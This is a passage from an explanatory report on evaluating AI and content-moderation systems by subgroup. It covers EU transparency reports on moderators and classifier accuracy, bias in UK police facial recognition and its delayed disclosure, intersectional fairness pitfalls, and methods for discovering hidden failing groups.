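The reviewer counts also need careful interpretation. Spanish and Portuguese account for about two-thirds of the reviewers in Meta's table because, as Meta explains, those teams cover the whole world. The 3,045 Spanish-language reviewers don't work only on posts from Spain. All the counts combine Facebook and Instagram, and they exclude about 4,600 reviewers worldwide who handle content that needs no language skills, such as nudity. Those reviewers could judge an Irish speaker's appeal over a photo, but not over a joke written in Irish.

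Meta had 56 Croatian-language reviewers for 2.3 million Facebook users in Croatia, or 24 per million. It had three Latvian-language reviewers for 1.1 million users in Latvia, or fewer than three per million. Neither language looks well staffed beside Spanish, but Croatian had about nine times as many reviewers per user as Latvian.

Under the templates, a moderator now counts towards a language only with at least upper-intermediate skills (level B2 on the European scale), and someone who speaks three languages well counts in all three. The counts for each language therefore add up to more moderators than a company has. Meta's previous report listed 310 moderators for English, but under the new rules Meta listed every moderator as proficient in English.

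Across the eight platforms in the Danish study, none had moderators for all 24 languages:

| Platform | Official EU languages with moderators | Danish-speaking moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 23 | 25 |
| YouTube | 23 | 24 |
| TikTok | 22 | 11 |
| Snapchat | 13 | 56 |
| LinkedIn | 12 | 0 |
| X | 9 | 0 |
| Pinterest | 8 | 0 |

The number of languages a platform covers is also a coarse measure. Facebook and Instagram cover 23 languages, but they have one moderator for Maltese, two for Latvian and three for Estonian. Snapchat covers only 13 languages, yet it has more Danish-speaking moderators than any of the other platforms. TikTok cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 between 2023 and 2025, while the number of languages it covers stayed the same. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati also notes that few reports state whether moderators work full time,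 so even a large team may do little work in a given language.

The amount of content in each language would be a better denominator than the number of users, because moderators review posts and some users post far more than others. In 2025 Manuel Tonneau and colleagues compared the moderator counts in the European reports with estimates of how much people post in each language. They found that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had fewer moderators relative to content than English. A Spanish team that looks large in a European table can therefore be small for the amount of Spanish content it has to cover.

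### Accuracy, precision and recall in the standardised reports

The new templates include measures that don't depend on appeals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results from the first round of reports, covering the same eight platforms and six months as the Danish study.

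The three measures together also reveal something the platforms did not report, namely how common rule-breaking was among the items they tested. Call accuracy A, precision P and recall R, and let v be the share of tested items that break the rules. The system misses v(1 − R) of all items and wrongly flags vR(1 − P)/P. Together these are all its errors, or 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

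The last column below applies this formula, assuming that each platform calculated all three measures on the same items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 0.52 | under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.97 | 0.73 | under 2% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
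| YouTube (ads) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, although its automated systems miss 48% of the content they should catch. As with the hypothetical scam filter, rule-breaking posts are so rare that missing nearly half of them hardly affects accuracy.

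YouTube's figures are more extreme. A recall of 0.0015 means automation catches 15 of every 10,000 items that break the rules. If 1.1% of items break the rules, a system that removed nothing would also be 98.92% accurate. YouTube may be counting only removals made without human involvement and treating everything its systems send to human reviewers as missed. That would make the low recall less alarming, but YouTube's recall and TikTok's would then measure different things.

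TikTok's figures are consistent with each other only if about 96% of the items it tested broke the rules, which can't be true of everything posted there. TikTok probably tested its system on posts that it already suspected or had already removed. A recall of 0.938 on such posts reveals little about violations that nobody noticed. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may be lower partly because Facebook used a more demanding test, so ranking platforms by recall could penalise the company with the more informative figure.

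Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 84%, which cannot all describe the same items. At that precision and recall, wrong flags make up at most 6% of items and misses at most 5%, so accuracy must be at least 89%. A plain average over several classifiers wouldn't explain the difference, because the same limit applies to averages. Snapchat must have used different items or different weights for different measures.

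Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. That check could include this arithmetic. They also found that many of the reports don't match the EU's database of individual moderation decisions.

### Who reported by language

Only four of the eight platforms broke the measures down by language: Facebook and Instagram for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. The paper elsewhere describes LinkedIn as reporting by country, but its count of three platforms that did so is consistent only if LinkedIn reported by language.

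Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, and can't for some types, so it used country as a substitute. A country figure combines languages, such as Dutch and French in Belgium. Nearly all posts in Ireland are in English, so a figure for Ireland shows almost nothing about how Snapchat's systems handle Irish.

Still, Snapchat has a point that some content has no clear language. A photo with a two-word caption may not contain enough text to identify its language, and the templates leave out items whose only problem is in the picture. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that Pinterest gave no breakdown because its content is mostly visual. On such a platform, the language rows could be correct and still cover only a small fraction of removals. A sensible report would show the share of removals with no assigned language in its own row, so readers could see how much the breakdown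 covers.

Companies that do hold the data have less excuse. A platform that moderates comments automatically has the text, and can run language-identification software on a sample if it doesn't want to label every comment. Trujillo and colleagues suggest allowing alternatives such as country figures, but only under stated conditions and with an explanation. That seems better than requiring companies to fill 24 rows with figures they can't calculate.

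The second round of standardised reports, for January to June 2026, was due by the end of August. Comparing a platform's figure for a language with its own earlier figure is safer than comparing it with another platform's, provided the company has kept the same method. Companies may correct old reports, but they must label each version and keep all of them public for five years. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), for example, has versions from 27 February and 1 April, so anyone citing it should state which one they used.

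### Meta's single global figure

Outside its European reports, Meta publishes a much coarser measure. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts worldwide enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. About one in eleven of Facebook's enforcement decisions was therefore wrong.

This measures mistakes more directly than the overturn rate does, but it combines every language in the world. An overall error rate of 9% is possible even if every decision is wrong in a language with less than 9% of the decisions, so it also can't rule out a precision of 60% in Amharic or Burmese.

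In the standardised European reports, precision was 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram. These figures are for automated moderation in an earlier period, while the global ones measure enforcement as a whole, so the difference between them is not evidence that Europeans get better moderation than everyone else.

Meta has also expressed its mistakes as a share of all content. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. That allows up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion pieces. It is also compatible with a 9% error rate among removals if Meta removes about 1% of content or less. A user whose post has disappeared can judge the chance that Meta made a mistake much better from the error rate among removals.

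Averaging over time can hide failures in the same way. Readers know from Meta's written description that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. If wrongful removals had exactly doubled for one day, the quarterly total would have risen by only about 1%.

### Categories that hide decisions

A breakdown by language is less useful when the report doesn't show what the platform removed. The templates provide detailed categories, but the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that platforms put about 240 million decisions in six months under "other". This category covered 91% of Snapchat's decisions, 70% of Facebook's, 49% of Instagram's and 29% of TikTok's. Snapchat also left the type of action unclear in 45% of its decisions, so readers often can't tell what the problem was or what Snapchat did about it.

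Sometimes the vagueness begins with the form users fill in. Someone who reports illegal content on Facebook can choose copyright, defamation, privacy, elections or "other". Hate speech and intimate images shared without consent both go under "other", even if the user names the law that the post breaks. As a result, 43% of the notices Facebook received are classed as "other". Meta could not break these down precisely from the form alone, but it could add more options or sort the written answers.

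A change in what a platform counts can have an even larger effect. Snapchat reported more than 50,000 notices a month about the sexual exploitation and abuse of minors in the first half of 2025, and about 100 a month in the second half. The number fell because Snapchat stopped counting reports that users make inside the app and counted only those sent through a special form for illegal content. Its total for all notices fell from 760,000 a month to about 1,000 for the same reason.

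Without that explanation, a reader could wrongly conclude from the drop that child safety had greatly improved, or that Snapchat had started ignoring reports. When a company changes its counting method, it should publish at least one period's figures under both the old and new methods, so that readers can separate the effect of the new method from any change in what happened.

### Measuring errors from outside

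Researchers can avoid the companies' definitions by collecting posts themselves and asking fluent speakers to label them. Tonneau and another group of colleagues did this for HateDay, a random sample of tweets posted on 21 September 2022 in eight languages. Publicly available hate-speech detectors performed much worse on these tweets than on the usual academic test sets, especially in non-European languages. A good result on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence of good performance on ordinary posts. The study didn't test the platform's own models, so it doesn't give an error rate for the platform.

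The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews and surveys. It reported that North African moderators had to judge posts in Arabic dialects from other regions. Even a separate figure for Arabic would therefore combine posts that moderators understand well with posts they may misread. Interviews can uncover a problem that a company's categories hide, but they can't measure how often it occurs. European law would not require figures for any of the four languages, because none is an official EU language.

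Companies could measure precision by language with fairly few checks. If fluent speakers checked 400 randomly chosen removals in a language and found that 90% were right, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Covering all 24 official languages would take 9,600 checks per report, and the results would not depend on who appeals. In a language with fewer than 400 removals, the company could check every one.

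Recall takes much more work to measure, because people have to look for violations among posts the system did not act on. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 100,000 posts will include only about 100 violations. A company can reduce the work by checking more of the posts that its filter scored as likely violations and weighting the results to correct for this. But it still has to check some low-scoring posts, since a filter that works poorly in Maltese may give a threat in Maltese a low score.

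## Reporting by race, sex, age and their combinations

Most records of an AI system's decisions don't include the race of the person concerned, whereas a post's language is usually clear from its text. A company that wants to report by race has to get that information first. It also has to decide which groups to compare, and whether to look at combinations such as Black women or older men.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed why combinations matter in *Gender Shades* (2018). They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, then tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. One of them, from the Chinese company Face++, is the classifier with 90% accuracy mentioned earlier. These were its error rates:

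| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker skin | 34.5% | 0.7% | 16.5% |
| Lighter skin | 9.8% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Both | 21.3% | 0.7% | 10.0% |

Almost all the program's errors were on women, especially darker-skinned women, and it hardly ever misjudged darker-skinned men. A report by skin colour alone would have given error rates of 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, and readers would have assumed that the program often misjudged darker-skinned men.

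According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Buolamwini and Gebru's study prompted NIST to start testing facial recognition for demographic differences in late 2019. Facial recognition searches for a particular person's face, while the systems in the study guessed a person's sex.

### How to evaluate subgroups

1. Start from the harm, and choose the groups most exposed to it. In a police face search, the main harm is that an innocent person becomes a suspect. The United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.
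2. Obtain the attribute for everyone or for a random sample, and record how.
3. Pick the error that causes the harm. A hospital worried about missed illness needs recall, while a police force worried about false suspicion needs the false positive rate.
4. Calculate the rate for each group and each important combination. Print the counts beside it, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
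5. Compare the groups by difference and by ratio, because each can mislead without the other.
6. Decide how large a gap calls for action, preferably before seeing the results. Hiring audits can borrow the four-fifths rule, but most fields have no such convention.

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Michael Madaio and colleagues held interviews and workshops on these choices with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The teams struggled to choose performance measures, identify the groups that mattered most and collect suitable data. They had little contact with the people their systems affected, and commercial pressure led them to put customers ahead of marginalised groups. Under those conditions, a team can easily test whichever groups are already labelled in its data without first working out which groups matter most. The study covers too few companies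 to show how common this is.

### The UK police face search

British police can search about 19 million photographs of people in custody, held on the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns the custody photographs that look most similar. It can leave out any whose similarity score falls below a threshold. Forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

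The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results on 4 December 2025. The test reported in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited from actors' and extras' agencies and from the police cadets. Researchers searched for these people among roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men.

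In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, or 99.91%. That figure is excellent for every group, but it covers only people who are in the database. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer was not there, so any photograph the software returned was of the wrong person. The table shows the share of these searches that returned at least one photograph, by the threshold on the similarity score:

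| Person searched for | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| All Asian people | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| All Black people | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
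| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| All white people | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| All women | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| All men | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| Everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the 5.5% rate for Black people combines 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so it is far from the rate for either group. At the same threshold, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

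The strictest threshold removes the false matches but misses more of the people it should find. Overall recall falls from 99.0% at 0.80 to 91.9% at 0.90, and the drop differs by group. At 0.90 the software found 99.0% of Asian men and 83.0% of Black men. Black men had one of the lowest false positive rates at 0.80 and the lowest recall at 0.90, which a report on only one type of error would not show.

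### Ratios, differences and chance

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at some settings. That is correct for a threshold of 0.80, but the ratio changes enormously with the threshold:

| Threshold | Black women | White women | Ratio | Difference |
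|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99 | 9.8 points |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 12 | 35.3 points |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 4.8 | 56.7 points |

Someone who read only the ratios would think the software became fairer as the police lowered the threshold, although the extra risk to Black women rose almost sixfold. The ratio of 99 is also unreliable, because the 0.1% for white women probably comes from a single false match. One more false match would roughly halve the ratio, and one fewer would leave it undefined.

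The rate for Black women is much more precise, but it still depends on only 60 people. The laboratory's standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The test ran roughly ten of these searches per volunteer, and if the searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. It is about twice that because false matches cluster on particular people, so an evaluator who treated every search as independent would overstate the precision of the result.

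### What the police setting implied

The Home Office wrote in its summary that the software was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". It gave no rate for any group and did not name the threshold. It did state that, at the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the police setting was probably about 0.80 or lower. If so, about a tenth or more of searches for Black women who were not in the database would have returned somebody else under test conditions.

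These rates could be different in real searches. The police database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, which gives the software many more chances to find a look-alike. Police pictures can also be much worse than the volunteers' photographs, which were generally sharp and well posed. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the similarity scores, so police may need to adjust the threshold.

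A false match harms the person in the database who becomes a possible suspect, not the person in the submitted picture. National Physical Laboratory researchers therefore worked out whose photographs would come first when the software was wrong. At a threshold of 0.70, with the same number of searches for each of the six groups, the software returned a wrong person in 34% of searches. Black women made up 37% of the top candidates.

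When the researchers changed the mix to match police arrests, the overall rate fell to 13% and Black women's share of the wrong candidates fell to 9%, with the same software. But Black women accounted for only 1% of those arrests, so they were still about nine times as common among the wrong candidates as among the people arrested. White men were 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. These shares would change again with the real database, which doesn't hold equal numbers of photographs from each group.

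### Who knew before publication

The public learned of the results about 21 months after the Home Office did:

| Date | Who learned of the bias |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Home Office |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs |
| October 2024 | Home Office ministers |
| Late November 2025 | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator |
| December 2025 | The public |

The dates for the Home Office and ministers come from *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Sarah Jones (2026). The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

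Wilding and Boffey obtained documents showing that the National Police Chiefs' Council responded to the early findings by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

That drop is hard to interpret. On the test pictures, even a threshold of 0.90 kept 92% of the true matches, so perhaps most of the candidates that disappeared were the wrong people and the forces lost little of value. But real police pictures may be so poor that many true matches get low scores, in which case the forces lost a useful tool. To find out, they would have to record which candidates investigators later confirmed or ruled out, and count them by group.

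Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The laboratory's figures come from a controlled test, so a deployment report would need the numbers from actual investigations.

### What changed in 2026

In March, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for discriminatory outcomes, including those caused by who is on a watchlist. The Home Office had relied on trained users and investigating officers to catch false matches, a safeguard the laboratory did not test. Police inspectors published their findings in November, and Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, describes how this safeguard sometimes failed.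 Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and some made too few enquiries before acting. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces.

The government announced new legislation the same month. Under the plans in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police technology will need independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court order against a force that breaks the rules. A duty to publish each group's rates at the threshold in use would also let outsiders check the results.

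The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and forces can start using it in 2027. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), it made no errors on the same volunteers at any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981. This is a large improvement on the old software, which uses a different threshold scale. In 2025 the Home Office accurately described the new algorithm as one "which can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". By November 2026 it was calling the algorithm "without bias", with no mention of settings.

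The new algorithm's error rates still depend on the threshold setting. At a threshold of 2,010, its false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. At 7,727, it found 90.2% of Black women and 96.0% of white men. A force that lowers the threshold to cope with blurred pictures could leave the error-free range.

At 2,010, the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if its differences are not significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. A better criterion would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the test to rule out anything bigger.

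### Gaps that appear only in combinations

In the police test, the figures by sex and by ethnicity at least hinted at the high rate for Black women. Sometimes the separate breakdowns give no hint at all. Suppose a system makes decisions about four groups of equal size, with these invented error rates:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| White | 16% | 4% | 10% |
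| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A report by sex shows a 10% error rate for both women and men, and a report by race shows the same rate for both Black and white people. Neither report shows that the error rate for Black men and white women is four times the rate for Black women and white men.

Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. If developers adjust a system until the rates by sex and by race match, they can push its errors into particular combinations of the two without noticing.

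Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations, and so the number of people needed to test them all. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. Adding disability, recorded as yes or no, makes 80. If each needs 400 people, the evaluator needs 32,000. Including broader groups, such as disabled women of any age and ethnicity, brings the number of groups to compare to 269. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations and 59,048 groups in all, and with that many comparisons some large gaps will appear by chance. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst-treated group among all those that simple rules can define is computationally hard in the worst case, although standard learning methods often manage it in practice.

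The police test reported results for at most two attributes at a time. Dividing its Asian, Black and white volunteers by sex and four age bands would have left about 16 people in each group. False matches were most common for Black women and for people in their twenties, so young Black women may have had the highest rate, but the laboratory did not publish their rate. For most reports, it's reasonable to choose a few combinations based on expected harm and say which others the test was too small to cover.

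### Finding out who belongs to which group

Asking people to describe themselves is usually the most accurate method, and the volunteers in the police test defined their own ethnicity. But some people decline to answer, and those who decline because they distrust an institution may have had the worst experience of it. Leaving them out can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. The categories also hide differences within groups. In the police test, "Asian" included people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background, and the 24 volunteers recorded as "mixed and other" had no row of their own.

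A company can instead have people or software infer the attribute from a photograph. This records how someone looks to the labeller, which may be what matters if the concern is how others treat them. Software can also fail on the same people as the system under test. If an evaluator had used Face++ to sort faces by sex, it would have labelled more than a third of the darker-skinned women as men.

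Names and addresses are cheaper still. American regulators have estimated borrowers' race by combining their surnames with census data on their neighbourhoods. This works badly where people of different races share surnames and streets. Suppose a system fails 20% of one group and 5% of another, the groups are the same size, and the estimate puts 80% of each group in the right one. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the failures, the measured rates are

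0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%

so a gap of 15 points shrinks to 9. The error can also run the other way. If people in mostly Black neighbourhoods get worse results because of something about the neighbourhood, using the address to guess race will exaggerate the gap between Black and white people. An evaluator can estimate the size of the problem by asking a random sample of people directly and comparing their answers with the guesses.

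In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation makes data about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation harder to collect than data about age or sex, because it places special restrictions on the former. A company can ask people for explicit consent, as in the police test with volunteers in Britain. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also lets providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, use the restricted data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

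In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 that kept the requirement of strict necessity. Organisations should check the final wording before relying on the wider permission. The permission covers testing but does not oblige anyone to publish the results by group. The ban on sharing the data also makes it harder for outside researchers to repeat the tests.

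### When unequal results are fair and equal results are not

The most serious criticism of subgroup evaluation is that its comparisons are hard to interpret. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups when the groups themselves differ, so more data and a better model don't remove the difference.

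In one of their cases, called covariate shift, the groups have a different mix of characteristics, but people with the same characteristics face the same risk whichever group they belong to. In symbols, P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X the characteristics and A the group. As an invented example, suppose a hospital model flags every patient with severe symptoms, and in both groups 10% of patients with mild symptoms and 60% of those with severe symptoms are ill.

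| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild symptoms | 800 patients, 80 ill | 500 patients, 50 ill |
| Severe symptoms | 200 patients, 120 ill | 500 patients, 300 ill |
| Recall | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 350 (86%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 200 of 650 (31%) |
| Precision | 120 of 200 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

The model correctly gives patients with the same symptoms the same prediction, because their risk is the same. Group B's false positive rate is still three times group A's, which can look like discrimination. Forcing the rates to match would hurt group B. To bring group B's false positive rate down to 10%, the hospital would have to ignore about two-thirds of the group's severe patients, and recall would fall from 86% to 28%.

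To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to have the same mix of characteristics as one group, then compare the reweighted performance with that group's actual performance. Here, the two groups together have 1,300 patients with mild symptoms, of whom 130 are ill, and 700 with severe symptoms, of whom 420 are ill. Reweighting them to group B's even mix gives a recall of 86%, the same as group B's, so the difference in symptoms explains the whole gap.

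Now suppose that illness often causes only mild symptoms in group B, so that 40% of its mild patients are ill instead of 10%. Group B then has 500 ill patients, of whom the model flags 300. Its recall is 60%, the same as group A's, so comparing recall would not reveal a problem. But the model misses 200 ill patients in group B, whose mild symptoms mean something different from group A's. Reweighting the combined population to match group B's mix of symptoms gives a recall of about 74%, which shows that group B's recall is 14 points lower than its symptoms would predict.

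Both versions assume that the records include everyone. If the hospital tested all of group A but only the severe patients in group B, it would miss group B's mild cases, and its records would show a recall of 100% for that group. Selection can do more damage when it depends on both the outcome and the group, because a model can then predict risk correctly for everyone in the records but wrongly for the population it serves. An evaluator can't detect this from the same records without knowing how people came to be included.

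In response, a report should add a few things to its rates by group:

- the share of each group that has the condition, and how the groups differ on factors such as severity;
- a comparison of similar people, either within each level of severity or by reweighting;
- how often each predicted level of risk turns out to be right in each group;
- how cases entered the data, and for whom the outcome is unknown.

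Reports should include both the raw and the adjusted comparisons. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poor model can pass the adjusted comparison. A model that flagged only patients with mild symptoms would be useless, but in the first version of the example it would still show no gap after reweighting for symptoms. Someone also has to decide which differences to adjust for. If group B has more severe symptoms because its members wait longer to see a doctor, adjusting for severity makes the model look fair but doesn't show the delay.

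The method's results also vary on real data. When the researchers used American census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, the other characteristics in the data explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. When they predicted who had public health insurance, those characteristics generally did not explain the difference, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group.

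This criticism applies less to the police test. The laboratory knew who every volunteer was, photographed them all under the same conditions and searched for everyone, and the false positive rate counts only people who were not in the database. A difference in how often groups commit crimes can't explain why the software confuses Black women with each other. The criticism would apply more to figures from real investigations, because police mostly discover that a match was wrong by pursuing it, and they may pursue matches for some groups more readily than for others.

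## Finding failing groups that no one listed

The breakdowns so far start from a list of groups, such as hospitals, languages or ethnicities. A system can also fail a group that nobody put on the list. To find such a group, someone has to start from the failures and work out what they have in common.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The best-known case of hidden stratification involves a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured its AUC for collapsed lung at 0.87. A radiologist then reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

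The data did not record which patients had a drain, so the radiologist labelled the test images. 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, and precision fell from 90% to 60%. The model had apparently learned to detect the drain. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill, so the model's good score came mostly from the patients for whom detection mattered least.

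This method depends on a reviewer recognising the pattern. A hospital can instead list the important kinds of case in advance, but somebody has to think of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues made such a list for hip fractures and found a recall of 98% overall and 90% for the 38 subtle fractures.

They also let software sort the X-rays of collapsed lungs into groups of similar images. In the group with many errors, 17% of the patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. Anyone comparing the two groups could have spotted the drains. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same technique produced almost no useful groups.

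### How software searches for groups

Automatic subgroup discovery usually has four steps:

1. A neural network turns each case into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar cases.
2. An algorithm groups cases whose vectors lie close together, or looks for regions with many errors.
3. A person or a language model describes in words what the cases in each group share.
4. The evaluator measures the error rate again on cases that played no part in the search.

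*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a network trained on pictures and their captions, which turns images and phrases into vectors that can be compared. The software can therefore describe a group by finding phrases that match its images. In 1,235 test settings where the researchers already knew which group a model failed on, Domino found 36% of the groups, and earlier methods found less than a quarter. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the system has no failing group.

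Some groups go undetected because of the first step. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, networks learn during training to ignore details that don't matter to their task. If a failure depends on how a machine took the image, the vectors may not contain the information needed to find it.

The descriptions can also be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to describe where an object detector did badly, based on groups of photographs chosen by two discovery tools. The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on these new photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that kind of object. 61% of the descriptions were correct,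 compared with 35% when students saw a random set of errors.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were no more likely to be correct (60%). Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools select too heavily for errors. A tool might group the snowy stop signs that the detector missed but leave out those it found, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that snow caused the misses.

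Checking which cases belong to a group takes people's time, but they don't have to label every case. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had software choose which errors to ask people about. For several groups of comments in a toxicity test, the software needed only 2% to 10% of the labels to identify the group's members with competitive accuracy.

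### Why the search needs fresh data

A search through many groups is likely to find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time for everyone, and software divides 10,000 cases into 200 random groups of 50. There is about an 85% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 22% or more. If the evaluator then draws 50 new cases from that group, the chance of seeing a rate of 22% or more again is below 1%.

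*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a plain search for failing groups can badly mislead. The researchers searched five public datasets for groups defined by up to four recorded attributes, such as married women, in which a model had an unusually low AUC. The five worst groups in each dataset averaged 22 to 29 people, and their AUCs were 0.64 to 0.95 below the overall AUC. Only one of these 25 groups passed a significance test on separate data.

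When the researchers made the software prefer larger groups with a better balance of positive and negative cases, 99 of the top 100 groups passed in a census dataset and 22 of the top 100 passed in a bank's dataset. The gaps were much smaller, averaging 0.05 in the census data and 0.16 in the bank data for the five worst groups that passed. No groups passed in the smallest dataset, which had 690 people.

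Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, found the same problem in a language model's errors. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 115 questions about documents and used about half the results to look for patterns. In one run, the error rate in that half was 36 points lower for texts that mentioned many entities than for other texts, but the difference was 5 points in the other half. A separate search program found a group with a 93% error rate, but none of the patterns the researchers tested passed their checks.

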